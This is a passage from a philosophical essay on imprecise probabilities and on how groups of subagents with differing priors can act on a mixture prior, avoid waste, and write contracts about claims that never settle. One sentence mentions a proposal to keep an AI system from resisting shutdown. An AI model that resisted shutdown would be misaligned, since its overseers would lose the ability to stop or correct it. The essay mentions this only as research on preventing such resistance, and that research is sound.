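*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) describes a reply that several philosophers have made. Suppose the person judges each option by its average result at the least favourable probability in her range, and always chooses the option that does best on this measure. She would refuse either bet on its own. But she can foresee that if she accepts A, she will then accept B, because B turns a worst case of –$5 into a certain +$5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too. So her first choice is between +$5 and nothing, and she accepts both bets. Mahtani objects that people with imprecise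 probabilities bet in an unstable way, so the person can't rely on predicting her own later choice. Mahtani thinks there may still be a defence of imprecise probabilities, but that it "does not come cheap".

The third column of the table shows what both sides assume. If H never settles, no money changes hands, so accepting both bets gains nothing. If H has an even chance of settling, accepting both gains $5 half the time. Accepting both is still at least as good as refusing both, so Elga's argument survives in a weaker form as long as there is some chance of settlement. It fails for claims that can't settle, and also if the bettor has to deposit $10 for each bet in advance, since she may never get the $20 back.

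The phrase "if it isn't true" could be read to cover the unsettled case, so that bet A pays $15 and bet B costs $10 unless somebody proves H. The two bets together would then gain $5 for certain. But they would be bets on whether somebody will prove H, which will have an answer by any given deadline. At most they would show that she needs a precise probability that somebody will prove H, rather than for H itself.

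### Payoffs that need no umpire

A bet can't be paid until somebody finds out who won, but other payoffs don't depend on anyone finding out. If crabs feel pain, stunning them does some good whether or not anyone ever confirms it.

Elga's two bets can be rebuilt from payoffs of this kind. Suppose a group runs a programme that stuns crabs at the north harbour before they are cooked. The group counts treating one lame sheep as one unit of good. The programme does 25 units of good if crabs feel pain and none if they don't. The group receives two offers.

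- It can end the northern programme and use the money to treat 15 sheep. That is a net loss of 10 if crabs feel pain and a gain of 15 if they don't.
- It can start a programme at the south harbour that spares as many crabs but costs less, with money that now treats 10 sheep. That is a net gain of 15 if crabs feel pain and a loss of 10 if they don't.

Subagent A gives crab pain a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. A expects to lose 7.5 units on the first offer and gain 12.5 on the second, while B expects to gain 12.5 on the first and lose 7.5 on the second. If each has a veto, the group refuses both offers, even though accepting both would spare the same number of crabs and treat five more sheep.

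We can see that this was a mistake without learning anything about crabs. The two programmes do the same amount of good for crabs, whatever that amount is, so they differ only by five lame sheep, which anyone can count. Even someone who thinks there is no fact about what a crab feels should agree. The choice can't be defended by saying that the bet never settles, because no one has to pay anyone. Harman's remark that bettors care about discovery is true of people who bet money, but a group that cares about crabs wants to spare them pain whether or not anyone discovers it.

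De Finetti wanted the conditions for settling a bet fixed in advance so that two bettors couldn't dispute who had won. Subagents can't win influence from each other by betting on crab pain because those bets never settle. But their group acts as a single decision-maker with no opponent, and it can still make choices about crabs that are sure to do less good than other available choices.

The example doesn't prove that the group needs a precise probability of crab pain. A and B each prefer accepting both offers to refusing both, so they only have to consider the offers together. That is harder if the offers come a year apart and nobody foresees the second one. The first offer amounts to selling a ticket on crab pain at 0.6, and the second to buying one at 0.4. A group that buys only below 0.2 and sells only above 0.8 will always refuse both, while a group with any single cutoff will always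 accept at least one. This is a good reason for a group that makes hundreds of such choices to use one exchange rate between crabs and sheep, but it doesn't show what the rate should be or require every member to believe in it.

### DiGiovanni's case against precise probabilities

Even if betting arguments don't require precise probabilities, there may be other reasons for or against having them. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people often shouldn't have a single precise probability. He distinguishes degrees of belief, the weights someone gives to possibilities when deciding what to do, from the odds at which that person would bet. He says certain-loss arguments only weakly constrain degrees of belief. He also thinks it is circular to claim that precise believers make better decisions if "better" means higher expected value according to precise beliefs.

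DiGiovanni argues that good principles of reasoning don't narrow a probability down to one number. One such principle is to spread probability evenly over possibilities that nothing distinguishes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. An even spread over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is under half a metre, but an even spread over face areas gives 1/4, and one over volumes gives 1/8. Preferring simpler theories doesn't settle such questions either, because people can measure simplicity in many ways. DiGiovanni concludes that anyone who picks one of the numbers the principles allow has no reason for choosing it over the others.

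He represents such a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions. The natural decision rule, called *maximality*, is to prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. His main example is whether pausing AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, to which someone might give a probability between 0.45 and 0.65. If an open letter in favour of a pause grew from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, every distribution in the set might shift a little. A pause would still have the higher expected value under some distributions and the lower under others, so the person should remain undecided. Somebody whose precise probability had been one half would now have to favour a pause.

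One objection is that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni grants that they are vague, but says that some unavoidable arbitrariness is no reason to add more. He gives a similar answer to people who would weight the distributions and average them. The doubts that prevented a precise probability usually prevent precise weights too, and equal weights depend on how one describes the problem, as with the cubes. This answer fits a solitary thinker better than a group of subagents that have been betting, because the subagents' influence already supplies weights that partly reflect their past predictions. But where no bet has ever settled, the weights are only the starting shares, and his objection applies fully to them.

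Others defend precise probabilities by pointing to forecasters, whose precise probabilities for political events score much better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that this record doesn't show that precise numbers are informative about the far future, and he quotes Tetlock's view that forecasters can predict almost nothing ten years ahead beyond the obvious. His reply is strongest for claims that never settle, because nobody can have a track record on them. It is weaker for a question that settles next month, where a forecaster who says "between 0.3 and 0.7" is probably withholding information that would improve their score.

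The most serious objection is that maximality permits too much. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that it doesn't determine whether a donor should support a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria or one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets may increase the population, which could have very good or very bad effects on the distant future. Some critics conclude that something must be wrong with the imprecise beliefs. DiGiovanni thinks this reasons backwards, from the answer people want to the beliefs they should hold. He adds that the rule still settles ordinary choices, since no sensible probability distribution makes it safer to wander into traffic than to stay on the pavement.

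People have to choose even when bets never settle, but DiGiovanni argues that their choices need not reveal precise probabilities. When maximality leaves several options open, people can decide between them on other grounds, such as a duty not to take part in cruelty. The probability someone gives when forced to guess need not be what she believes.

This works for a single choice about crabs, but it can fail for the group with two harbours. The group might keep the northern programme because it dislikes risking cruelty, and turn down the southern one because the sheep are certain to suffer. Each decision has a respectable reason, but together they leave five sheep untreated for no benefit. DiGiovanni maintains that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid such results without acting against their preferences. He is also sympathetic to the view that losses spread over time don't show irrationality,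 because a person should be judged only on what she believes and wants at each moment. That view may excuse the group's reasoning, but the five sheep would still go untreated.

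## Can a group act on one probability while its members still disagree?

The group with two harbours could have treated five more sheep by using one exchange rate for both offers, without its subagents agreeing about crabs. Critch and Russell proved a general version of this, the *Mixture Lemma*. If several subagents judge policies by their own probabilities and goals, then for every Pareto-optimal policy there is a set of weights, one for each subagent, that makes it the best policy for one imaginary decision-maker. She thinks one subagent's description of the world is correct, doesn't know which, and gives each description a probability equal to that subagent's weight.

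The proof is mostly geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the results that subagents A and B expect from it. The group may also pick a policy by lottery, which fills in the space between the points and makes the shape convex, with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

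Now suppose A and B share the same goals, so that one function $U$ measures how good an outcome is for both. The policy then maximises

$$w_A\sum_x P_A(x)\,U(x)+w_B\sum_x P_B(x)\,U(x)=\sum_x\big(w_A P_A(x)+w_B P_B(x)\big)\,U(x),$$

where $x$ runs over everything that might happen under the policy. The bracket on the right is itself a probability distribution, the average of the two priors weighted by influence. This is the group's *mixture prior*. A group with shared goals that wastes nothing therefore acts on a single mixture prior, even if none of its internal bets ever settles.

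Suppose an optimist gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and a pessimist gives it 30 percent. Both count the catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the precaution that would prevent it as a loss of 10. If they have equal influence, the group acts on 15.5 percent and takes the precaution. If the pessimist has only a quarter of the influence, the group acts on 8.25 percent and doesn't. The group takes the precaution only if the pessimist's share is above 9/29, or about 31 percent.

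For this one decision, either choice is Pareto-optimal, because the pessimist expects the precaution to gain 20 and the optimist expects it to lose 9. The lemma constrains the group more when it faces several such decisions. Its choices must then all fit a single cutoff, which is the most it will pay to prevent the catastrophe, or they waste something, as with the two harbours. The cutoff can be anywhere between 1 and 30.

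Acting on a mixture prior differs from holding an ordinary opinion with the same probability. Suppose the pessimist gives each of two dams a 30 percent chance of failing, the optimist gives each 1 percent, and both think the failures are independent. If they have equal influence, the group gives each dam a 15.5 percent chance of failing. The pessimist gives a double failure a 9 percent chance and the optimist 0.01 percent, so the group acts on 4.5 percent. Someone who gave each dam 15.5 percent and thought the failures were independent would give a double failure only 2.4 percent. The group acts as if one failure made the other more likely, which neither member believes. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which member is right, because one failure would be strong evidence that the pessimist is right.

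### Where the starting shares come from

If the optimist and the pessimist expect the same observations until the group has to decide, their starting shares determine whether it takes the precaution.

Critch's earlier version assumes negotiation, which suits members with different goals. If members with the same goals negotiated, the more stubborn one would probably end up with more influence, even though its stubbornness is not evidence about catastrophes.

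Equal shares depend on how one counts the members, so they are less neutral than they look. Suppose a group contains one pessimist and three optimists with slightly different reasons for their optimism. If each member counts separately, the pessimist gets a quarter and the group refuses the precaution. If the three optimists count as one camp, the pessimist gets half and the group takes the precaution. Equal probabilities in the cube factory example depend in the same way on how one describes the cubes.

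Shares that members earned by betting on other questions raise the same doubt as with rain and crabs, and they don't distinguish between two members who have predicted everything else equally well.

The weights work as the imaginary decision-maker's probabilities, so the starting shares are a prior, and DiGiovanni's objection applies to them as much as to any other prior. They may be worse in one respect. A person can give reasons for a prior about catastrophes, but a share set by counting members or by old bets about rain has nothing to do with catastrophes.

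However, the shares matter only when the members would choose differently. If the catastrophe would cost 2,000 instead of 100, the precaution would be worth taking at any probability above 0.5 percent, so even the optimist would want it. If it would cost 20, neither member would want the precaution. The starting shares determine the choice in the cases in between, where each member can see a large difference between the two options even when the group sees almost none.

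Averaging also goes wrong if the members hold different evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of an urn with few white balls. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer wants to know whether they drew an even number of white balls. Someone who drew a white ball gives "even" a probability of 10 percent, because the other person must have drawn white too for the number to be even. If both people say 10 percent, the average is 10 percent. But the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Subagents that share one memory and know one another's priors avoid this problem, because no member has evidence that the others lack.

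### Members who agree for opposite reasons

The mixture prior gives the group a single probability only if its members share their goals. Suppose one member wants a project to succeed and puts the chance of success at 90 percent, while the other wants it to fail and puts that chance at 10 percent. Success is worth 10 to the first member and –10 to the second, and failure is the reverse. Each expects to gain 8 if the project goes ahead, so both approve. But they could not both expect to gain under any shared probability, because their payoffs always sum to zero.

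Now suppose each member also loses 1 if the project goes ahead. Each still expects to gain 7, but together they lose 2 whether the project succeeds or fails. If the group weighs the two members' gains equally, no probability of success can justify the project, yet both members want it.

Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and customs to end a way of life they consider backward, and others because they expect so little traffic that a way of life they value will survive. He argues that an outsider deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give this agreement no weight, because a preference deserves respect for the reasons behind it, and here the reasons conflict.

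The Mixture Lemma still applies to the group with the project, but its imaginary decision-maker has strange goals. She wants what the first member wants if the first member's description of the world is correct, and what the second member wants otherwise. With equal weights, she gives success a probability of 50 percent. She approves the project because she expects it to succeed in the case where she wants success and to fail in the case where she wants failure. To predict her choice from that probability, someone would also need to know how her goals depend on whose description is correct.

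Economists have proved that this problem is general. Mongin describes a theorem about a group whose members differ in both beliefs and goals. If the group follows the same axioms of rational choice as its members and respects every unanimous preference, it must copy either the probabilities or the goals of one member. To act on one probability while giving weight to everyone's goals, it has to override some unanimous preferences.

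Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for which unanimous preferences to override. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it.

- Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann gives this a probability of two thirds and Bill one third. Each expects to gain, but no shared belief would make both of them want the bet.
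- Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90 percent chance but won't risk her own money. Barry gives it 30 percent and is willing to put up the million for half of the profit. Both would want this deal under any shared probability above one in six, so it passes the test.

No member has to hold the shared belief, and it doesn't even have to lie between their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if each member may be wrong, all of them may be. They also show how to apply the test without knowing anyone's beliefs. A suitable belief exists exactly when, for every weighting of the members, their weighted total rises in at least one possible outcome. The project fails the test because with equal weights the total falls by 2 in both outcomes.

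Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake fails too. If both gave red the same probability $p$, Alice would prefer the bet to an even split only if $30p > 20$, or $p > 2/3$, and Bob would prefer it only if $p < 1/3$. No shared probability would make both prefer the bet, so Gilboa and colleagues would not count it as an improvement, even though Critch and Russell recommend it because both principals want it.

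An earlier result by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which the 2014 paper summarises, shows how a group with different goals can act on one probability. If the group follows its members' unanimous preferences only on matters where their beliefs agree, it must average their goals and their beliefs separately. With equal weights, the group would give the project a 50 percent chance of success and turn it down, even though each member expects to gain 7 from it.

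This sacrifice seems reasonable for one person's subagents, since the person bears both members' losses. It is harder to impose on separate people, who may feel entitled to make their own bets. If nobody can ever observe whether the project succeeded, both members can keep thinking they got what they wanted, and the group will never find out that one of them was wrong.

### What prices mean when experts bet

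The price is a weighted average of the subagents' beliefs when they bet in proportion to those beliefs, but it may not be when they bet in other ways. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, describes experts who make many small money bets with one another until their prices meet. The price at which an expert will bet on an event depends on the probability she gives it and on how much an extra dollar would be worth to her if it happened. As she bets on the event, she stands to be richer if it happens, so an extra dollar in that case is worth less to her and her price falls. The expert on the other side stands to be poorer if it happens, so that expert's price rises.

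In Nau's example, one expert starts out willing to bet against the event at prices from 0.3 upward, and the other to bet on it at prices up to 0.4. The second expert can tolerate twice as much risk, measured as $20,000 against $10,000. Their prices meet at 0.3652. With the utility functions that Nau assumes, the logarithm of the odds at this price is the average of the logarithms of the two experts' odds, with the second expert counting twice:

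$$\ln\frac{0.3652}{0.6348}=\tfrac13\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}+\tfrac23\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}.$$

If the first expert could tolerate more risk than the second, the price would be about 0.33. In both cases, the experts keep their original beliefs, since Nau assumes that they don't learn from each other. They stop betting because of the bets they already hold, which leave the first expert about $2,950 worse off if the event happens than if it doesn't, and the second expert about $2,950 better off. Nau concludes that the experts reach a consensus on *risk-neutral probabilities*, in which an observer can't separate belief from the value of money.

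This kind of consensus also depends on bets that settle. The prices move because the bets would make each expert richer in one outcome than in the other. If nobody will ever learn the outcome, the bets can't make anyone richer, and the experts' prices need not converge.

In Nau's other method, each expert has a limited stake, says how much of it she would risk at various prices, and bets separately with the same outsider. The outsider faces an average of the experts' positions, weighted by their stakes, and can't tell whether she is betting with one expert or several. If one expert puts the probability at 0.4 or less and another puts it at 0.5 or more, the outsider can make a guaranteed profit. The stakes limit this profit, which is 5 percent of the total stake in Nau's example. Its size measures how badly the experts disagree, so the disagreement stays visible, but the starting stakes still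 determine how much each expert counts.

### Groups that keep the range

Instead of averaging, a group can also act only when its members are unanimous, which amounts to applying maximality to their priors. If the members are the optimist and the pessimist, this rule ranks neither taking nor skipping the precaution above the other when it costs between 1 and 30. On the usual reading, which *Why Subagents?* adopts, the group then keeps what it has, so it goes on paying 10 for the precaution if it already does and otherwise never starts. The group no longer needs starting shares, but its decision now depends on an equally arbitrary starting position.

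In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) ask what unanimity requires of a group's set of priors. They build on a result by Danan and colleagues that if members want the same things and the group adopts every preference they share, each of the group's priors must be an average of the members' priors. Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if no member thinks one option is at least as good as another, the group shouldn't think so either. Then, however one prior is picked from each member, the group's set must include at least one average of the priors picked.

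In their example, a reform gains 30 in the good case and loses 70 in the bad case, so it is worth adopting if the good case has a probability above 0.7. Ann puts this probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither concludes that the reform is at least as good as doing nothing. A group that acted only on 0.8, which is within the range their opinions span, would still adopt it. Under the added condition, the group must keep at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Any such probability is below 0.7, so the group cannot endorse the reform.

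The optimist and the pessimist each have only one prior, so there is only one way to pick a prior from each member. A group that acts on 15.5 percent therefore satisfies both conditions. A group that keeps the whole range from 1 to 30 percent also satisfies them, so respecting shared preferences doesn't force the group to choose either one.

If the members have different goals, unanimity is much more demanding. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, summarises another result by Danan and colleagues, that a group respecting every unanimous preference can keep only priors acceptable to all the members whose goals it counts. The members who gave the project 90 and 10 percent share no such prior, so the group would have to ignore one member's goals.

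Nakamura proves that overlapping ranges aren't enough for a group to count every member's goals if members find some priors more plausible than others. Even if two members have almost the same range, the group can't count both members' goals when one finds 0.40 most plausible and the other 0.41. The requirement is this strict because the group must respect even spurious agreements, and a group willing to override those can avoid it. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, suggest that the original no-betting test may be too narrow for members who don't have precise probabilities.

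### Would the members sign the range away?

*Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, uses pizza to illustrate how two members with vetoes could gain from a contract. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

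They can do better if each gives up one of these vetoes. If one kind of swap comes up more often than the other, they use a lottery to decide whether each veto lapses, with the odds set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell show that such a deal is possible whenever the group ranks two options but can't rank a third against either of them. Groups should therefore keep signing contracts until they act like a single maximiser.

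Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown, disputes this. He argues that a group can avoid waste without filling its gaps if it never accepts an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the pair gives up pepperoni for anchovy, it must not later accept mushroom, which it likes less than pepperoni. It can follow this rule without ranking pepperoni against anchovy.

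Sami Petersen traces Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion to their assumptions that the group's members look only one swap ahead and keep what they have unless everyone prefers the alternative. A group that compared whole sequences of swaps would reject any plan that ended with mushroom if another plan ended with pepperoni. Wentworth replied to Thornley that small examples leave out most of the trades a larger world would offer. Petersen replies that the result holds for decision problems of any size, and that a group with mistaken expectations about future offers still does as well as its knowledge allows.

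Wentworth and Lorell note that the group members they describe are shortsighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign contracts. They suggest that a designer, or evolution, might have supplied the foresight.

A group can avoid waste without first agreeing on a complete ranking, as the critics say, but the Mixture Lemma limits what it gains by this. If its members share their goals and it can choose by lottery, any plan that wastes nothing is also the best plan under some mixture prior. The group doesn't have to settle on the weights in advance, but each choice narrows the range of weights that fit its behaviour. Once it has paid 12 for one precaution and refused to pay 14 for an equally good one, its choices fit only a probability between 12 and 14 percent.

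### Contracts about claims that never settle

Two subagents can't carry out a contract to stun crabs only if crabs feel pain, just as they can't settle a bet on crab pain. But the contract about pizza depended only on which swaps came up and on the result of a lottery, and the subagents could observe both.

The optimist and the pessimist can sign a contract of this kind. Suppose the group already pays 12 for a precaution at one site, and the pessimist vetoes dropping it. The optimist vetoes paying 8 for an equally good precaution at a second site. If both give up their vetoes, the group replaces the first precaution with the second and saves 4.

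| | Dropping the precaution at 12 | Adding the precaution at 8 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (30%) | –18 | +22 | +4 |
| Optimist (1%) | +11 | –7 | +4 |

Both expect to gain 4, and would expect the same gain at any other probability, as long as the catastrophe is equally likely at the two sites. The contract works even if nobody ever finds out how likely the catastrophe was.

Subagents who disagree only about something unobservable expect the same offers, so the warning in *Why Not Subagents?* about differing beliefs doesn't apply to them. In a contract, their disagreement works like a difference in taste. If one subagent thinks the probability that crabs feel pain is 0.9 and another thinks it is 0.1, they will make the same choices as two subagents who agree on the probability but care about crabs to different degrees. Contracts can therefore remove waste from permanent disagreements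 about as well as from differences in taste.

After the swap, though, the group's choices don't determine its probability, because they fit any cutoff between 8 and 12, or a share for the pessimist of between 24 and 38 percent. The original precaution, at a cost of 10, is within that range. If that is the only decision left, no contract can settle it. The optimist expects to lose 9 by agreeing to the precaution, and the pessimist has nothing to offer in return because they both want the same things.

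The members also have to keep their word. If the group drops the first precaution before the second is available, the optimist could later refuse to pay for the second, and no court will enforce a promise between one person's subagents. Critch and Russell raise a similar worry about principals who may no longer want to uphold their agreement after losing a bet. When a contract is about something unobservable, no member ever loses a bet on it. But a subagent who gains influence by forecasting something else, such as the rain, may still demand better terms.
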